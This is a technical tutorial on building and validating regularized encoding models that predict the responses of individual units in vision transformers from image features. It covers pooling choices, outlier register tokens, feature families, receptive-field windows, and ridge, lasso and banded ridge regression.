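# Held-out validation of encoding models that predict artificial unit responses

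## What an encoding model of an artificial unit is

An encoding model predicts how strongly one unit of a neural network responds to an image, given a list of measured properties of that image. A researcher who suspects that a unit responds to dogs can mark which of ten thousand photographs contain a dog, fit a weight to that property, and check how well the fitted model predicts the unit's response to photographs not used in the fit. The technique comes from neuroscience, where it is used to predict the response of a neuron or a small block of brain tissue. When applied to artificial networks, it is part of interpretability research, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network compute.

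A *unit* is one scalar coordinate inside a network, such as a single neuron in one of its layers. The unit's *response* is the number it outputs for an image. If a unit outputs a separate number for each part of the image, its response is those numbers pooled into one, for instance by averaging. A *stimulus feature* is a measured property of the image used as a predictor. It is a *named feature* if its meaning can be put into words, like "contains a dog" or "energy at vertical orientation", and an *unnamed feature* otherwise, like a coordinate of another network's activations. A *held-out image* is one that the researcher used neither to fit the encoding model nor to choose any of its settings.

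In symbols, x is an image and y = f(x) is the unit's response to it. The features of the image form a list of numbers φ(x), and the encoding model's prediction is

ŷ = w·φ(x) + b

where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. With "contains a dog" as the only feature, a weight of 2.1 and a constant of 0.3, the model predicts 2.4 for every photograph with a dog in it and 0.3 for every other photograph. That is crude, but it is a complete encoding model. The prediction is linear in the features, which does not make it linear in the pixels: whether a picture contains a dog is a very complicated function of its pixels, and all of that complication sits inside φ.

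### Units inside a vision transformer

The units belong to a vision transformer (ViT). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design for sequences of words, to images with as few changes as possible.

The network first cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels on a side gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns the raw pixel values of each patch into a vector of fixed length D, which then serves as a token, like a word in a sentence. The network puts one extra token, the *class token*, at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no patch, and a classifier uses its final state as a summary of the whole image to produce a label. The network also adds a learned position vector to every token, because the tokens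 would otherwise contain no information about where each patch was in the image.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The first, attention, updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The second, a small two-layer network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately with the same weights. Each part adds its output to its input, so information from earlier blocks stays available.

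Most of the units that matter here sit in the middle of the MLP. Its first layer expands the token's vector to a greater width and applies GELU, a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero; its second layer shrinks the result back to length D. At token t, the value of middle-layer unit j is

aⱼ(t) = GELU(uⱼ·zₜ + cⱼ)

with zₜ the token's normalized vector, uⱼ the unit's incoming weights and cⱼ a constant. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, D is 768, the MLP is 3,072 wide and there are 12 blocks. That makes 36,864 MLP units, each of which gives 197 numbers for one image.

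A unit's value at one patch can depend on other parts of the image, because attention mixes information between tokens before the MLP processes each token separately. For example, the value at the top-left patch can depend on something at the bottom right.

Researchers count units in different ways. Because a ViT has no canonical list of neurons, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats every pairing of a token with a hidden dimension as a separate neuron, which gives up to 197 × 768 = 151,296 candidates. Under the definition above, the coordinate is the unit, and its values at different tokens are several readings of that unit. Pooling those readings into one response is a choice that can affect the results. A similar choice arises for predictors in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), which uses ViT layers to predict electrical recordings from the scalp. What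 a transformer layer contributes to an encoding model depends on how the researcher aggregates its tokens.

### From neurons to voxels to network units

*How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* traces encoding models back to Hubel and Wiesel, who showed that neurons in the primary visual cortex have receptive fields tuned to features of the image. The simplest of these receptive fields are tuned to the orientation of a local edge. Work in that tradition tended to test one hypothesis per experiment, using synthetic stimuli designed for that test. But a good description of a neuron's responses to bars and gratings may be of little use for predicting its responses to a street scene.

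System identification replaced that approach with a regression problem. In *Complete Functional Characterization of Sensory Neurons by System Identification*, Wu, David and Gallant (2006) describe how the experimenter collects pairs of stimulus and response and estimates a function that predicts the response to any stimulus. The experimenter uses about 90% of the data for the estimate and holds out the other 10% or so to check it. For neurons with nonlinear behaviour, one option in their review is a *linearized model*, in which the experimenter transforms the stimulus and then fits linear weights to the result. Here, φ denotes the transform and w the weights. They judge an estimate by how accurately it predicts new responses, above all to stimuli not used in the fit, rather than by its statistical significance. The rest of the method depends on this standard.

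Brain imaging researchers adopted this approach, but modeled voxels, which are small volumes of tissue in a functional MRI scan, instead of neurons. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (2008), Kay, Naselaris and colleagues fitted a model to each voxel in early visual areas that described its tuning for position, orientation and spatial frequency. They then used the models to identify which of many new photographs a person was looking at. The two subjects were Kay and Naselaris. They viewed 1,750 photographs for the fit and then 120 different ones for the test, according to HealthDay's *Brain Scans Let Computer Read Visual Activity*.

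Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* describes, step by step, the procedure that grew out of such work. Each set of features stands for a hypothesis about what part of the brain represents. The researcher fits a separate regression for every voxel, with a penalty that discourages large weights, and scores it on separate test data.

*Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* describes how researchers have since moved from features they designed by hand to features from inside artificial networks. *NeuroFlow* (2026) calls a pretrained visual network plus linear weights for each voxel the prevailing recipe. In these models of the brain, a vision transformer may supply φ(x) and a brain supplies y, whereas here a unit of the vision transformer supplies y and φ(x) comes from another source, such as human labels, simple image filters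 or a different network.

Nearly all of the statistical procedure used for brains also applies to networks, except the parts that deal with the physiology of scanning. Blood flow lags behind the stimulus, so Gallant Lab enters each feature several times at different delays and fits a weight to each copy. A network's response has no lag to correct. Brain researchers also show the same stimulus repeatedly to estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the random variation in the measurements. That idea needs rethinking for a unit with no random variation.

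### Encoding and decoding

Encoding predicts responses from features, while decoding predicts something about the stimulus from responses. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) correctly calls the two operations complementary, but that description can hide how different their answers are. The following example uses four invented images and two invented units.

| Image | Dog | Grass | Unit A | Unit B |
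|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog on a street | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog on a lawn | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

An encoding model of unit A with "dog" as its only feature explains at most one tenth of the variance in the unit's responses. Its best predictions are 2.5 for images with a dog and 1.5 for images without one. When "grass" is added as a second feature, a weight of 1 on dog and 3 on grass reproduces the column exactly. Unit A responds mostly to grass and a little to dogs.

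A threshold on unit A alone cannot decode "dog", because A's response to the empty lawn (3) falls between its responses to the two dog pictures (1 and 4). But A minus B is 1 for both dog pictures and 0 for the other two, so the two units together decode "dog" perfectly, even though unit A responds mainly to grass and unit B gives the same response with or without a dog. Unit B gets a weight of −1 because it cancels the grass response in A. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes the same effect in brain data, where a voxel that carries only noise can receive a large negative weight because it cancels the noise in its neighbour.

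So the decoder shows that a weighted sum can extract information about dogs from these two units together, but it doesn't explain what drives either unit. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that computation in a sensory system goes from stimulus to response. An encoding model follows that direction, while a decoder that recovers the stimulus reverses it.

Machine learning researchers usually call decoding *probing*. They train a classifier on a layer's activations to see whether it can recover some property of the input. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) repeat a standard warning in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that a probe may detect only a correlation between activation and concept, which the network itself may not use. Encoding models have a similar problem because a feature can predict a unit's response just by correlating with whatever drives it.

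### Approximating a function that is already known

Neuroscientists fit encoding models because they have no other way to determine f. Wu and colleagues note that researchers can usually record from a single neuron in a living animal for only a few hours, and that its responses vary with the randomness of spiking and with anaesthesia or the animal's state of mind. Scanning people is also slow. Gallant Lab's *Natural Images fMRI Data (vim-1)*, the data behind the photograph study, took 70 runs over five days for two subjects.

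The limits on recording from biological neurons don't apply to artificial units. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that an experimenter can record the activity of every unit in an artificial network at once, for any stimulus, and can also read every weight. One pass of an image through a trained ViT-Base gives the values of all 36,864 MLP units, and a second pass of the same image gives the same values.

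Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish success on new measurements of the same stimuli, on new stimuli from the same population, and on stimuli from a different population. They regard the first as weak evidence. A decoder that learned to tell particular photographs of cats from particular photographs of dogs would still work on new recordings of responses to those photographs, even recordings from the retina, where nobody expects the categories to be neatly separated. Repeating the measurement on an artificial unit provides no further evidence, because the unit gives the same response to the same image each time. An encoding model of the unit therefore has to be tested on images that are new to the model.

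An encoding model is less accurate than f, the function it approximates, but it is much shorter. ViT-Base has 86 million parameters, and the response of a unit in a late block depends on a large share of them. Anyone can compute f for a given picture with very little computation, but nobody can look at the weights and say what sort of picture will produce a large response. Barrett and colleagues argue more generally that full experimental access has not brought an understanding of what these networks learn. An encoding model can be as short as "three for grass, plus one for a dog", which a person can remember and apply to a picture without running the network.

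Activation maximization, which Barrett and colleagues discuss, is one quicker way to get a short description of a unit. It synthesizes images that drive the unit as hard as possible, and a person then describes what they have in common. Sometimes there is no sensible description, particularly for units in the middle layers of a network. Even when there is one, it covers only the top of the unit's response range. In the table, the image that drives unit A hardest is the dog on a lawn, and many people who saw only that picture would write down "dog".

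Held-out prediction catches this mistake. A model built on "dog" must predict a response to every image, including the dull ones, and it predicts a low response to an empty lawn where the unit gives 3. Fitting it to more dog pictures would not fix this. The test also ranks rival descriptions, provided that they are tested on the same held-out images. Wu and colleagues prefer the model that predicts better, or the simpler one when two predict about equally well. However, a model with few weights on unnamed features can be simple and accurate without helping anyone understand what the unit does.

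## Choosing the unit, its response and the image features

Before fitting an encoding model, a researcher has to decide which unit to predict, how to reduce its 197 values per image to one, and which image features to predict it from. Two held-out scores for the same unit may not be comparable if researchers pooled its values differently.

### Which coordinate

The usual choice is an MLP neuron after its nonlinearity, the aⱼ(t) of the previous section. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses that definition for both language and vision transformers. A researcher can also record uⱼ·zₜ + cⱼ, the value that goes into GELU. The two values differ mainly when the input is negative, because GELU maps negative inputs close to zero. For example, −5 becomes 0.00 and −1 becomes −0.16. The input to GELU therefore has more variation for a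 regression to explain, but much of the extra variation hardly reaches the rest of the network. An encoding model could get a respectable R² just by predicting how far below zero a mostly silent unit sits, but that prediction would be of little use.

Another option is a coordinate of the *residual stream*, the running vector of length D that each token carries through the network and to which every block adds its output. These coordinates are easy to record, but there is less reason to expect any one of them to mean something. Take any rotation of the 768-dimensional space, apply it to everything that writes to the stream, and undo it in everything that reads from the stream. The network still computes exactly the same function, but every coordinate now holds a mixture of the old ones. (The normalization steps complicate this slightly. They subtract the mean of the coordinates, which singles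 out one direction, so the rotation has to leave that direction alone.)

The same trick fails in the middle of the MLP. The nonlinearity there acts on each coordinate separately, so mixing neurons changes what the network computes, although renumbering them does not. For example, a simpler nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

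This shows only that the residual axes need not mean anything. Adam, a common training algorithm, scales its steps separately for each coordinate, and that alone could favour the axes. A nonlinearity doesn't guarantee that an MLP neuron has one meaning, either. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of "Rosetta neurons", which have a close match in an independently trained model, grows as a power of the total neuron count, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matched ones. The matched neurons become more selective as models grow, while the rest stay less selective. A researcher who samples units at random from a large ViT should therefore expect mostly the harder, less selective units, and one who picks attractive units by hand should report that.

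Attention heads are worse than the residual stream in this respect. A head projects every token's vector down to a short one (64 numbers in ViT-Base), takes a weighted sum of these over the tokens, and maps the sum back to the stream with a second matrix. There is no coordinate-wise nonlinearity between the two matrices, so inserting an invertible matrix after the first and its inverse before the second can completely change the head's 64 coordinates without changing its contribution to the stream. The length of the vector that the head adds to the stream is a safer response to predict because it stays the same.

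### One number per image

Suppose a network cuts images into only four patches, and one of its MLP units gives these values:

| Image | Values at the four patches | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dog in one corner | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Lawn, no dog | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

The lawn has the larger mean response, but the dog has a much larger maximum. Neither ranking is wrong, because the mean measures how much of the image drives the unit, while the maximum measures how strongly the best patch drives it.

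The pooling also has to suit the image features. Suppose an image has four patches, and the unit gives 8 on every dog patch and 0 elsewhere. Its mean response is 2 for a dog that fills one patch and 6 for a dog that fills three. The feature "contains a dog" equals 1 for both pictures, so no weight on it can predict both responses. The feature "fraction of the image covered by dog" predicts them exactly with a weight of 8. With maximum pooling, the response is 8 for both pictures, so "contains a dog" is the suitable feature.

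Reading the unit at a single fixed patch keeps location information that pooling discards, but the response can change a lot when the dog moves. Reading it at the class token avoids pooling. In the last block of a classifier that uses only the class token, the unit's activation at that token is also the only one that can affect the label, because the MLP processes each token separately. In early blocks, the patches are a better place to read the unit, because the class token has had little opportunity to collect information about the image.

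### Outlier tokens

Pooling over patches assumes that a patch's token mostly describes that patch, which is false for a small number of tokens in many ViTs. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) mainly studied the largest version of DINOv2, a ViT trained on images without labels. They found that about 2% of tokens had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

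To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. A classifier could identify a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time from a normal token but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. On a dataset of aircraft types, however, classification accuracy was 79.1% from a random outlier and 17.1% from a random normal token. Darcet and colleagues think the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A late unit might therefore respond to "aircraft" at a patch of empty sky, and a map of its values would show the aircraft in the wrong place.

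How much outlier patches affect a pooled response depends on the unit. Suppose a residual-stream coordinate is 1 at 192 ordinary patches and 10 at four outliers. The mean is 1.18, of which the outliers contribute 17%, and the maximum is 10 regardless of what the other patches show. Another image that differs only in having six outliers has a mean of 1.28. The length of a patch's vector affects MLP neurons less, because their input is normalized.

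A few MLP neurons are a special case because they produce the outliers. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers in a base-size OpenCLIP model, a ViT trained to match images with their captions. The outliers appeared after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high values at the outlier positions across 1,000 images. When they copied the high values of such "register neurons" to a different patch and set them to zero elsewhere, the outlier moved to that patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. This is good causal evidence that register neurons produce the outliers, and it means that the function of some units in a ViT has little to do with any object or texture. A researcher who max-pools one of these units and regresses the result on a list of objects will probably get a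 low score, and might wrongly conclude that the list was too short.

Model size doesn't reliably predict whether a network has this problem. Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found them in small models too, including base-size OpenCLIP and the small version of DeiT-III, a ViT trained on labelled images, but not in base-size DINOv2. They also found that some patches of ordinary length in one DINOv2 model drew a great deal of attention from the class token, so an attention map can't replace a check of the lengths. In ViTs that merge patches as they go, the outliers stored different information from those in plain ViTs. For their comparisons, they define outliers as the longest 2% of tokens, which labels 2% of tokens as outliers even in a model that has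 none.

The simplest remedy is to plot the token lengths, leave out tokens above a cutoff when pooling, and report the score with and without those tokens. The cutoff depends on the model. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP. Another remedy is to study a network trained with *registers*, extra tokens that belong to no patch and take over the storage role. Darcet and colleagues found that one register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but the units in such a network differ from those in the original. Jiang and colleagues instead add an empty token to a finished network and move the register neurons' activity there. This works well for studying other units but is useless for studying the register neurons themselves, because the edit sets their value to zero at every patch of every image and leaves nothing to predict.

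### Candidate features

The oldest predictors still in common use are the energies of Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges, with a particular orientation and stripe width. Its energy at a location measures how much the image there resembles those stripes, regardless of exactly where the light and dark bars fall. St-Yves and Naselaris (2017), in *The feature-weighted receptive field*, used 96 of them, at 12 stripe widths and 8 orientations, to model voxels. Gabor energies take little compute, need no labels and have names such as "fine vertical stripes", but they miss anything more complicated than local texture. St-Yves and Naselaris describe a known failing of models built on them, which is that they predict less and less well in higher visual areas, and it would be natural to expect the same in late ViT blocks. The paper's filter settings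 also need converting, because its finest filter has 6 cycles per degree of visual angle on a photograph 20 degrees wide, or 120 cycles across the image, and a 224-pixel image can hold at most 112.

The filters don't have to be Gabors. *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity* describes a model that learned 625 filters from 50,000 small patches of photographs and then pooled their energies in groups of 25. Learned filters fit natural images more closely than Gabors do, but somebody has to look at each one to say what it measures. The patches rightly came only from the photographs used for fitting, since filters learned from the test photographs would compromise the test.

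Colour and contrast statistics, such as an image's average red, green and blue and the standard deviation of its brightness, take almost no computation. Each has a name, but they miss all spatial arrangement, since shuffling the pixels leaves them unchanged. They are useful mainly as a check on more interesting features. If average blueness predicts a unit's response as well as "sky" does, there is no good case yet for using "sky" to explain the unit.

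Human labels have the clearest names but take the most work to collect. Marking 100 concepts on 10,000 images takes a million judgments. Labels can also miss concepts that nobody thought to list, and a yes-or-no label doesn't record size or position. *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* describes the standard analysis in brain imaging as an encoding model whose features are labels for the experimental conditions. Rare labels are a problem in small image sets. In *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, which used only 96 images, many labelled features applied to a single image, and it was unclear whether their weights would carry over to new ones. Labels that tended to occur together also made the weights unstable, although this did not reduce prediction accuracy. Artificial units can be tested on far more images, which helps, but a concept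 that appears in 5 of 10,000 photographs still has only five examples.

Vision-language models can replace the million judgments with one pass per image and one per phrase. A model such as CLIP turns images and captions into vectors in the same space, so the similarity between an image's vector and the vector for "a photo of a dog" can serve as a dog score. The feature is named after the phrase someone typed, but the score may track something else that goes with dogs in captions, such as leashes or parks. Scores for different phrases also don't share a common scale, so some studies calibrate them first. Errors in the scores limit how well any encoding model built on them can perform.

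The remaining option is to use another network's activations. They need no labels, only a forward pass and many weights, and they usually leave out the least of what drives the response. St-Yves and Naselaris used 4,424 feature maps from an image classifier, and their model predicted voxels well in areas where Gabor filters are known to predict poorly. These features have no names, though. If the target is an artificial unit with a Rosetta neuron as its counterpart in the other network, the regression can also score very well by putting nearly all its weight on that counterpart. The researcher might then learn that unit 1,204 of one network behaves like unit 87 of another, but would still have to find out what unit 87 does.

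### Where in the image

Most of these features exist at every location, and the number of weights grows quickly if each location gets its own. The five convolutional layers that St-Yves and Naselaris used contain 1,376 feature maps but about 650,000 individual map pixels. Their *feature-weighted receptive field* gets by with one weight per map by assuming that a voxel pools every map over the same window:

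ŷ = Σₖ wₖ · [ Σₚ g(p) φₖ(p) ] + b

Here φₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, and g is a round Gaussian window with a centre and a radius. The window describes where the voxel's inputs come from, and the weights show which features matter there. Since the prediction isn't linear in the centre and radius, St-Yves and Naselaris tried a grid of windows (16,384 for the Gabor version). They fitted the weights for each window on 80% of the training images and kept the window that best predicted responses to the other 20%. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes a similar search that chooses the window and a ridge penalty together on 3,000 validation images. In both cases the window is part of the model, so the images used to choose it no longer count as held out.

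Reporting only the window's radius makes the unit look more local than it is, because each pixel of a feature map already covers an area of the image. The window's radius σ_g and the pixel's radius σ_f combine as σ² = σ_g² + σ_f², so a window of radius 3 over map pixels of radius 4 covers an area of the image with radius 5.

A single window shared by all features is a strong assumption. A unit might respond to sky in the top half of the image and to grass in the bottom half. Its weights for the top and bottom would then be 1 and 0 for sky, and 0 and 1 for grass. With a shared window, one feature's weights must be a multiple of the other's, so the model can't represent this unit. Real neurons can be like this. *Spatiofeatural receptive field modeling of primate IT cortex neurons* reports neurons in a high-level visual area that preferred eyes in the upper visual field and mouths in the lower.

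Transformers raise a different difficulty, because attention can bring in content from any position in the image. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte, 2025) compared several ways of predicting brain responses from DINOv2's tokens. For one subject, the class token alone explained 38% of the explainable variance, and a fixed spatial map for each brain region explained 49%. Ridge regression on all the tokens reached 56%, but used about 900 million weights, compared with 23 million for the fixed maps. A model whose pooling locations varied with the content of each image reached 60% with 28 million. The gaps were much smaller in another subject (33%, 37%, 37% and 42%), and these are brain responses, so the numbers don't transfer to ViT units. Still, the ordering suggests that a fixed window suits a unit at one patch in an early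 block better than a late unit at the class token.

A researcher can also map the receptive field directly, before choosing any features. In *V1T*, Li, Cornacchia and colleagues (2023) showed their models thousands of white-noise images and summed them, weighting each image by the unit's response. If brightness at a pixel tends to raise the response, that pixel is bright in the sum. They then fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to the result. Units of a ViT-based model had narrower fields than those of a convolutional one, with average horizontal spreads of 3.0 and 5.1. These were output units trained to imitate neurons in mouse visual cortex, not MLP neurons in an image classifier. The method misses a unit that responds equally to a bright bar and a dark bar, because the two cancel in the sum. It may also miss a late unit that needs a recognizable object, because such a unit may barely respond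 to noise.

Apertures avoid the cancellation by showing a pattern in only part of the image. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) borrowed rotating wedges and contracting rings from brain imaging to test a model whose vision part is a ViT. They assigned each unit the angle of the wedge and the distance from the centre of the ring that produced its largest responses, and excluded units that responded too weakly. This method quickly locates the peak of a unit's response, but it would give only one location for a unit with two preferred places, and measuring the extent of the receptive field would need a fuller analysis.

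### Shared ancestry

Suppose a unit in an OpenCLIP model responds strongly to a photograph of a mug with the word "dog" printed on it. Models of this family are prone to confusing a printed word with the object it names; Jiang and colleagues report that moving outliers onto the patches with the misleading text made OpenCLIP 43% more robust to it. If the dog scores come from a similar image-text model, the mug probably gets a high dog score as well. The encoding model then predicts the unit's response correctly, and the researcher concludes that the unit responds to dogs. Testing on held-out images won't expose the error, because the printed word also raises both the dog score and the unit's response on new mugs.

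Using a predictor from a differently trained network reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons" that recur across vision models with quite different training objectives. They found hardly any matches in untrained networks, so the resemblance comes from training and could include shared mistakes. A more independent check is to have people label a few hundred held-out images, including as many as possible on which the dog score looks doubtful. If the unit follows the score on images where the score and the labels differ, "responds to dogs" is the wrong description, even if R² is high.

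## Fitting the regularized regression

Once the researcher has settled on a unit, a pooling rule and a set of features, the data fit in a table. The matrix X has one row for each of the n images used for fitting and one column for each of the p features, and the vector y holds the unit's n responses. Ordinary least squares chooses the p weights with the smallest sum of squared errors on those images. That works for a dozen unrelated features and can fail badly for thousands of overlapping ones. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights and chooses w to minimize

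‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the sum of squared errors over the images. The second is λ times the sum of squared weights, where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The constant b is normally not penalized. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, removes b from the problem by first subtracting the mean from y and from every column of X.

At the minimum the derivative with respect to w is zero, so −2Xᵀ(y − Xw) + 2λw = 0. Rearranging gives

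w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is the least-squares formula, which breaks down when XᵀX has no inverse. That happens when one column is a combination of others, or when there are more features than images, and infinitely many sets of weights then fit equally well. A theorem in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) removes the difficulty: XᵀX + λI has an inverse for every λ above zero.

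### Shrinkage along each direction

The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows what the penalty does. It writes X as UDVᵀ. Each column vⱼ of V is a direction in feature space, meaning a weighted combination of the features, and the directions are at right angles to each other. The number dⱼ² is the sum of squares of that combination over the fitting images, so it is large if the images vary a lot along the direction. The column uⱼ of U lists where the images lie along it, scaled to length 1. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) substitutes this into the closed form and arrives, in a few lines of algebra, at

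w = Σⱼ vⱼ · dⱼ/(dⱼ² + λ) · (uⱼ·y)

Least squares scales direction j by 1/dⱼ, and ridge scales it by dⱼ/(dⱼ² + λ), so ridge keeps a fraction dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ) of the least-squares weight along that direction. At λ = 10, ridge keeps 100/110, or 91%, of the weight along a direction with dⱼ² = 100, and 1/11, or 9%, along a direction with dⱼ² = 1.

Two correlated features are enough to produce such a pair. Suppose there are 50 fitting images, and the features are "fraction of grass" and "average greenness", both standardized, with a correlation of 0.98. Their sum has d² = 50 × 1.98 = 99, and their difference has d² = 50 × 0.02 = 1. The images vary a lot in how green and grassy they are, but the two features rarely differ much within an image. Least squares must therefore estimate the weight on the difference from a few odd images, such as a green wall or a dry lawn. It might return 8 for grass and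 −5 for greenness when 2 and 1 would better predict responses to new images. Ridge shrinks the weight on the difference nearly to zero and barely changes the weight on the sum.

Ridge regression reduces the variance of the estimated weights. *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression* (2022) gives the variance of the least-squares estimate along a direction as σ²/d², where σ² is the variance the features leave unexplained. Hastie gives the ridge counterpart as σ²d²/(d² + λ)². Along the grass-minus-greenness direction, ridge cuts the variance from σ² to σ²/121, but it also biases the estimate, which on average recovers only 9% of the true weight. This bias does little harm as long as new images also vary very little along that direction.

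The regression needs regularization even though an artificial unit has no measurement noise, because the features never contain everything that drives the unit. The unexplained part differs from image to image, so weights tuned to it on 50 images are of no use on the next one. If the features almost determine the response, the unexplained variance σ² is small and the best λ is close to zero.

Hastie simulated the effect with 100 observations, 54 features and a true linear model that could explain 77% of the variance. The least-squares weights were erratic, while the ridge weights at a good λ were much closer to the true ones and predicted better. In another simulation with 100 observations, Hastie increased the number of features from well below 100 to well above it. The test error of the unpenalized fit rose sharply as the number of features neared 100 and fell again beyond it, because a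 model that is barely flexible enough to fit every data point has to vary widely between them. The test error of ridge with a well-chosen λ stayed fairly flat throughout. A researcher with 1,000 images and about 1,000 unnamed features should therefore be particularly wary of fitting without a penalty.

### Lasso and elastic net

Ridge almost never sets a weight to exactly zero. The lasso does, because it penalizes the sum of absolute weights, λ(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|), instead of the sum of squares. The difference is easiest to see with three unrelated features whose columns each have a sum of squares of 1. At λ = 1:

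| Feature | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Ridge divides every weight by 1 + λ. The lasso subtracts λ/2 from the size of every weight and stops at zero. So the lasso sets the fence's weight to zero and shrinks the largest weight less than ridge does.

The lasso suits a researcher who wants a short description in named features, like "grass, and a little dog". It can also predict better than ridge if the unit really does depend on only a few of the candidates. With unnamed features there is usually no reason to want a short list, and ridge is the better default. Correlated features are awkward for the lasso. If the list contains both "grass" and "lawn", the lasso may keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different set of images could reverse the choice. Hastie makes the same point about synonyms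 in document classification, where methods that select words run into trouble and ridge suffers less because it includes them all. (Ridge shares the weight among such features, which makes its individual weights hard to interpret.)

The elastic net mixes the two penalties as λ[(1 − α)‖w‖² + α‖w‖₁], where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights and α runs from 0 for ridge to 1 for the lasso. It still sets weights to zero, but it tends to keep correlated features together. It is probably a safer choice than the pure lasso for a few hundred named concepts, many of which overlap, but it adds a second setting, α, to tune.

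### One penalty per feature family

Using a single λ assumes that all the weights have the same typical size. Hastie shows that the ridge solution is the posterior mean of the weights if the errors are normally distributed and every weight comes from the same normal distribution around zero. In that case, λ equals the error variance divided by the variance of the weights. A researcher who puts Gabor energies, human labels and another network's activations into one ridge regression therefore makes this assumption across all three families.

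A single λ can penalize features unequally because of their scale. If a feature's values are ten times smaller, its weight must be ten times larger to make the same contribution, and the penalty on it is a hundred times larger. Standardizing the columns fixes this, but it doesn't correct for differences in family size. Suppose one family measures greenness in a single column and another measures grass in 100 nearly identical columns. With 1,000 images, the greenness column has d² = 1,000, and the shared grass direction has d² of about 100,000. At λ = 1,000, greenness keeps 50% of its weight and grass keeps 99%, because grass has more columns. A large family can also cause a small one to be penalized too heavily. If most of the large family's columns are irrelevant to the unit, it needs a strong penalty to prevent overfitting, and a single λ applies the same penalty to the small, useful family.

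Banded ridge regression gives each family its own penalty. With the features split into blocks X₁, …, Xₘ, it minimizes

‖y − Σᵢ Xᵢwᵢ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖wᵢ‖²

The Gallant Lab's *Learning and implementing Voxelwise Encoding Models* credits the theory behind using banded ridge regression on brain data to Nunez-Elizalde, Huth and Gallant. In *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) show that the method is equivalent to multiplying each feature family by its own constant and then running ordinary ridge. They also note that when a family doesn't help to predict new data, cross-validation tends to give it a very large penalty λᵢ, which in practice removes it from the model.

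In a test on 85,483 voxels from a person watching short films, with 22 families of features, banded ridge predicted the test data better than the best single family did and better than single-penalty ridge did. It also concentrated the explained variance in fewer families. Among the better-predicted voxels, the variance was spread over the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.7 families with banded ridge and 2.4 to 10.3 with single-penalty ridge (5th to 95th percentiles).

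Dupré la Tour and colleagues also describe a model built on the objects and actions in films that predicted responses in low-level visual areas, apparently because those objects and actions occur with particular kinds of motion. A joint banded model that also had motion features did not use the semantic ones in those areas. A joint banded model of a ViT unit could separate "sky" from average blueness in the same way. This only works if one feature family predicts better than the other. If the two families are identical, banded ridge cannot distinguish them, and the split between them can depend on details such as where the search for the penalties started.

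With 20 candidate values per family, that search covers 8,000 combinations for three families and 64 million for six. Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoid the full grid with a random search. It draws relative scales for the families at random and, for each draw, solves an ordinary ridge problem over a grid of overall penalties. Their other method adjusts the penalties by gradient descent. Both are in their open-source package, Himalaya.

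### The steps in order

The first step is to standardize each feature using only the fitting images. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) gives the usual formula, which takes the feature's mean and standard deviation over the fitting images, subtracts the mean, and divides by the standard deviation plus 10⁻⁸ to avoid division by zero. The same mean and standard deviation are then used for all other images. Recomputing them on the test images would let those images influence their own predictions.

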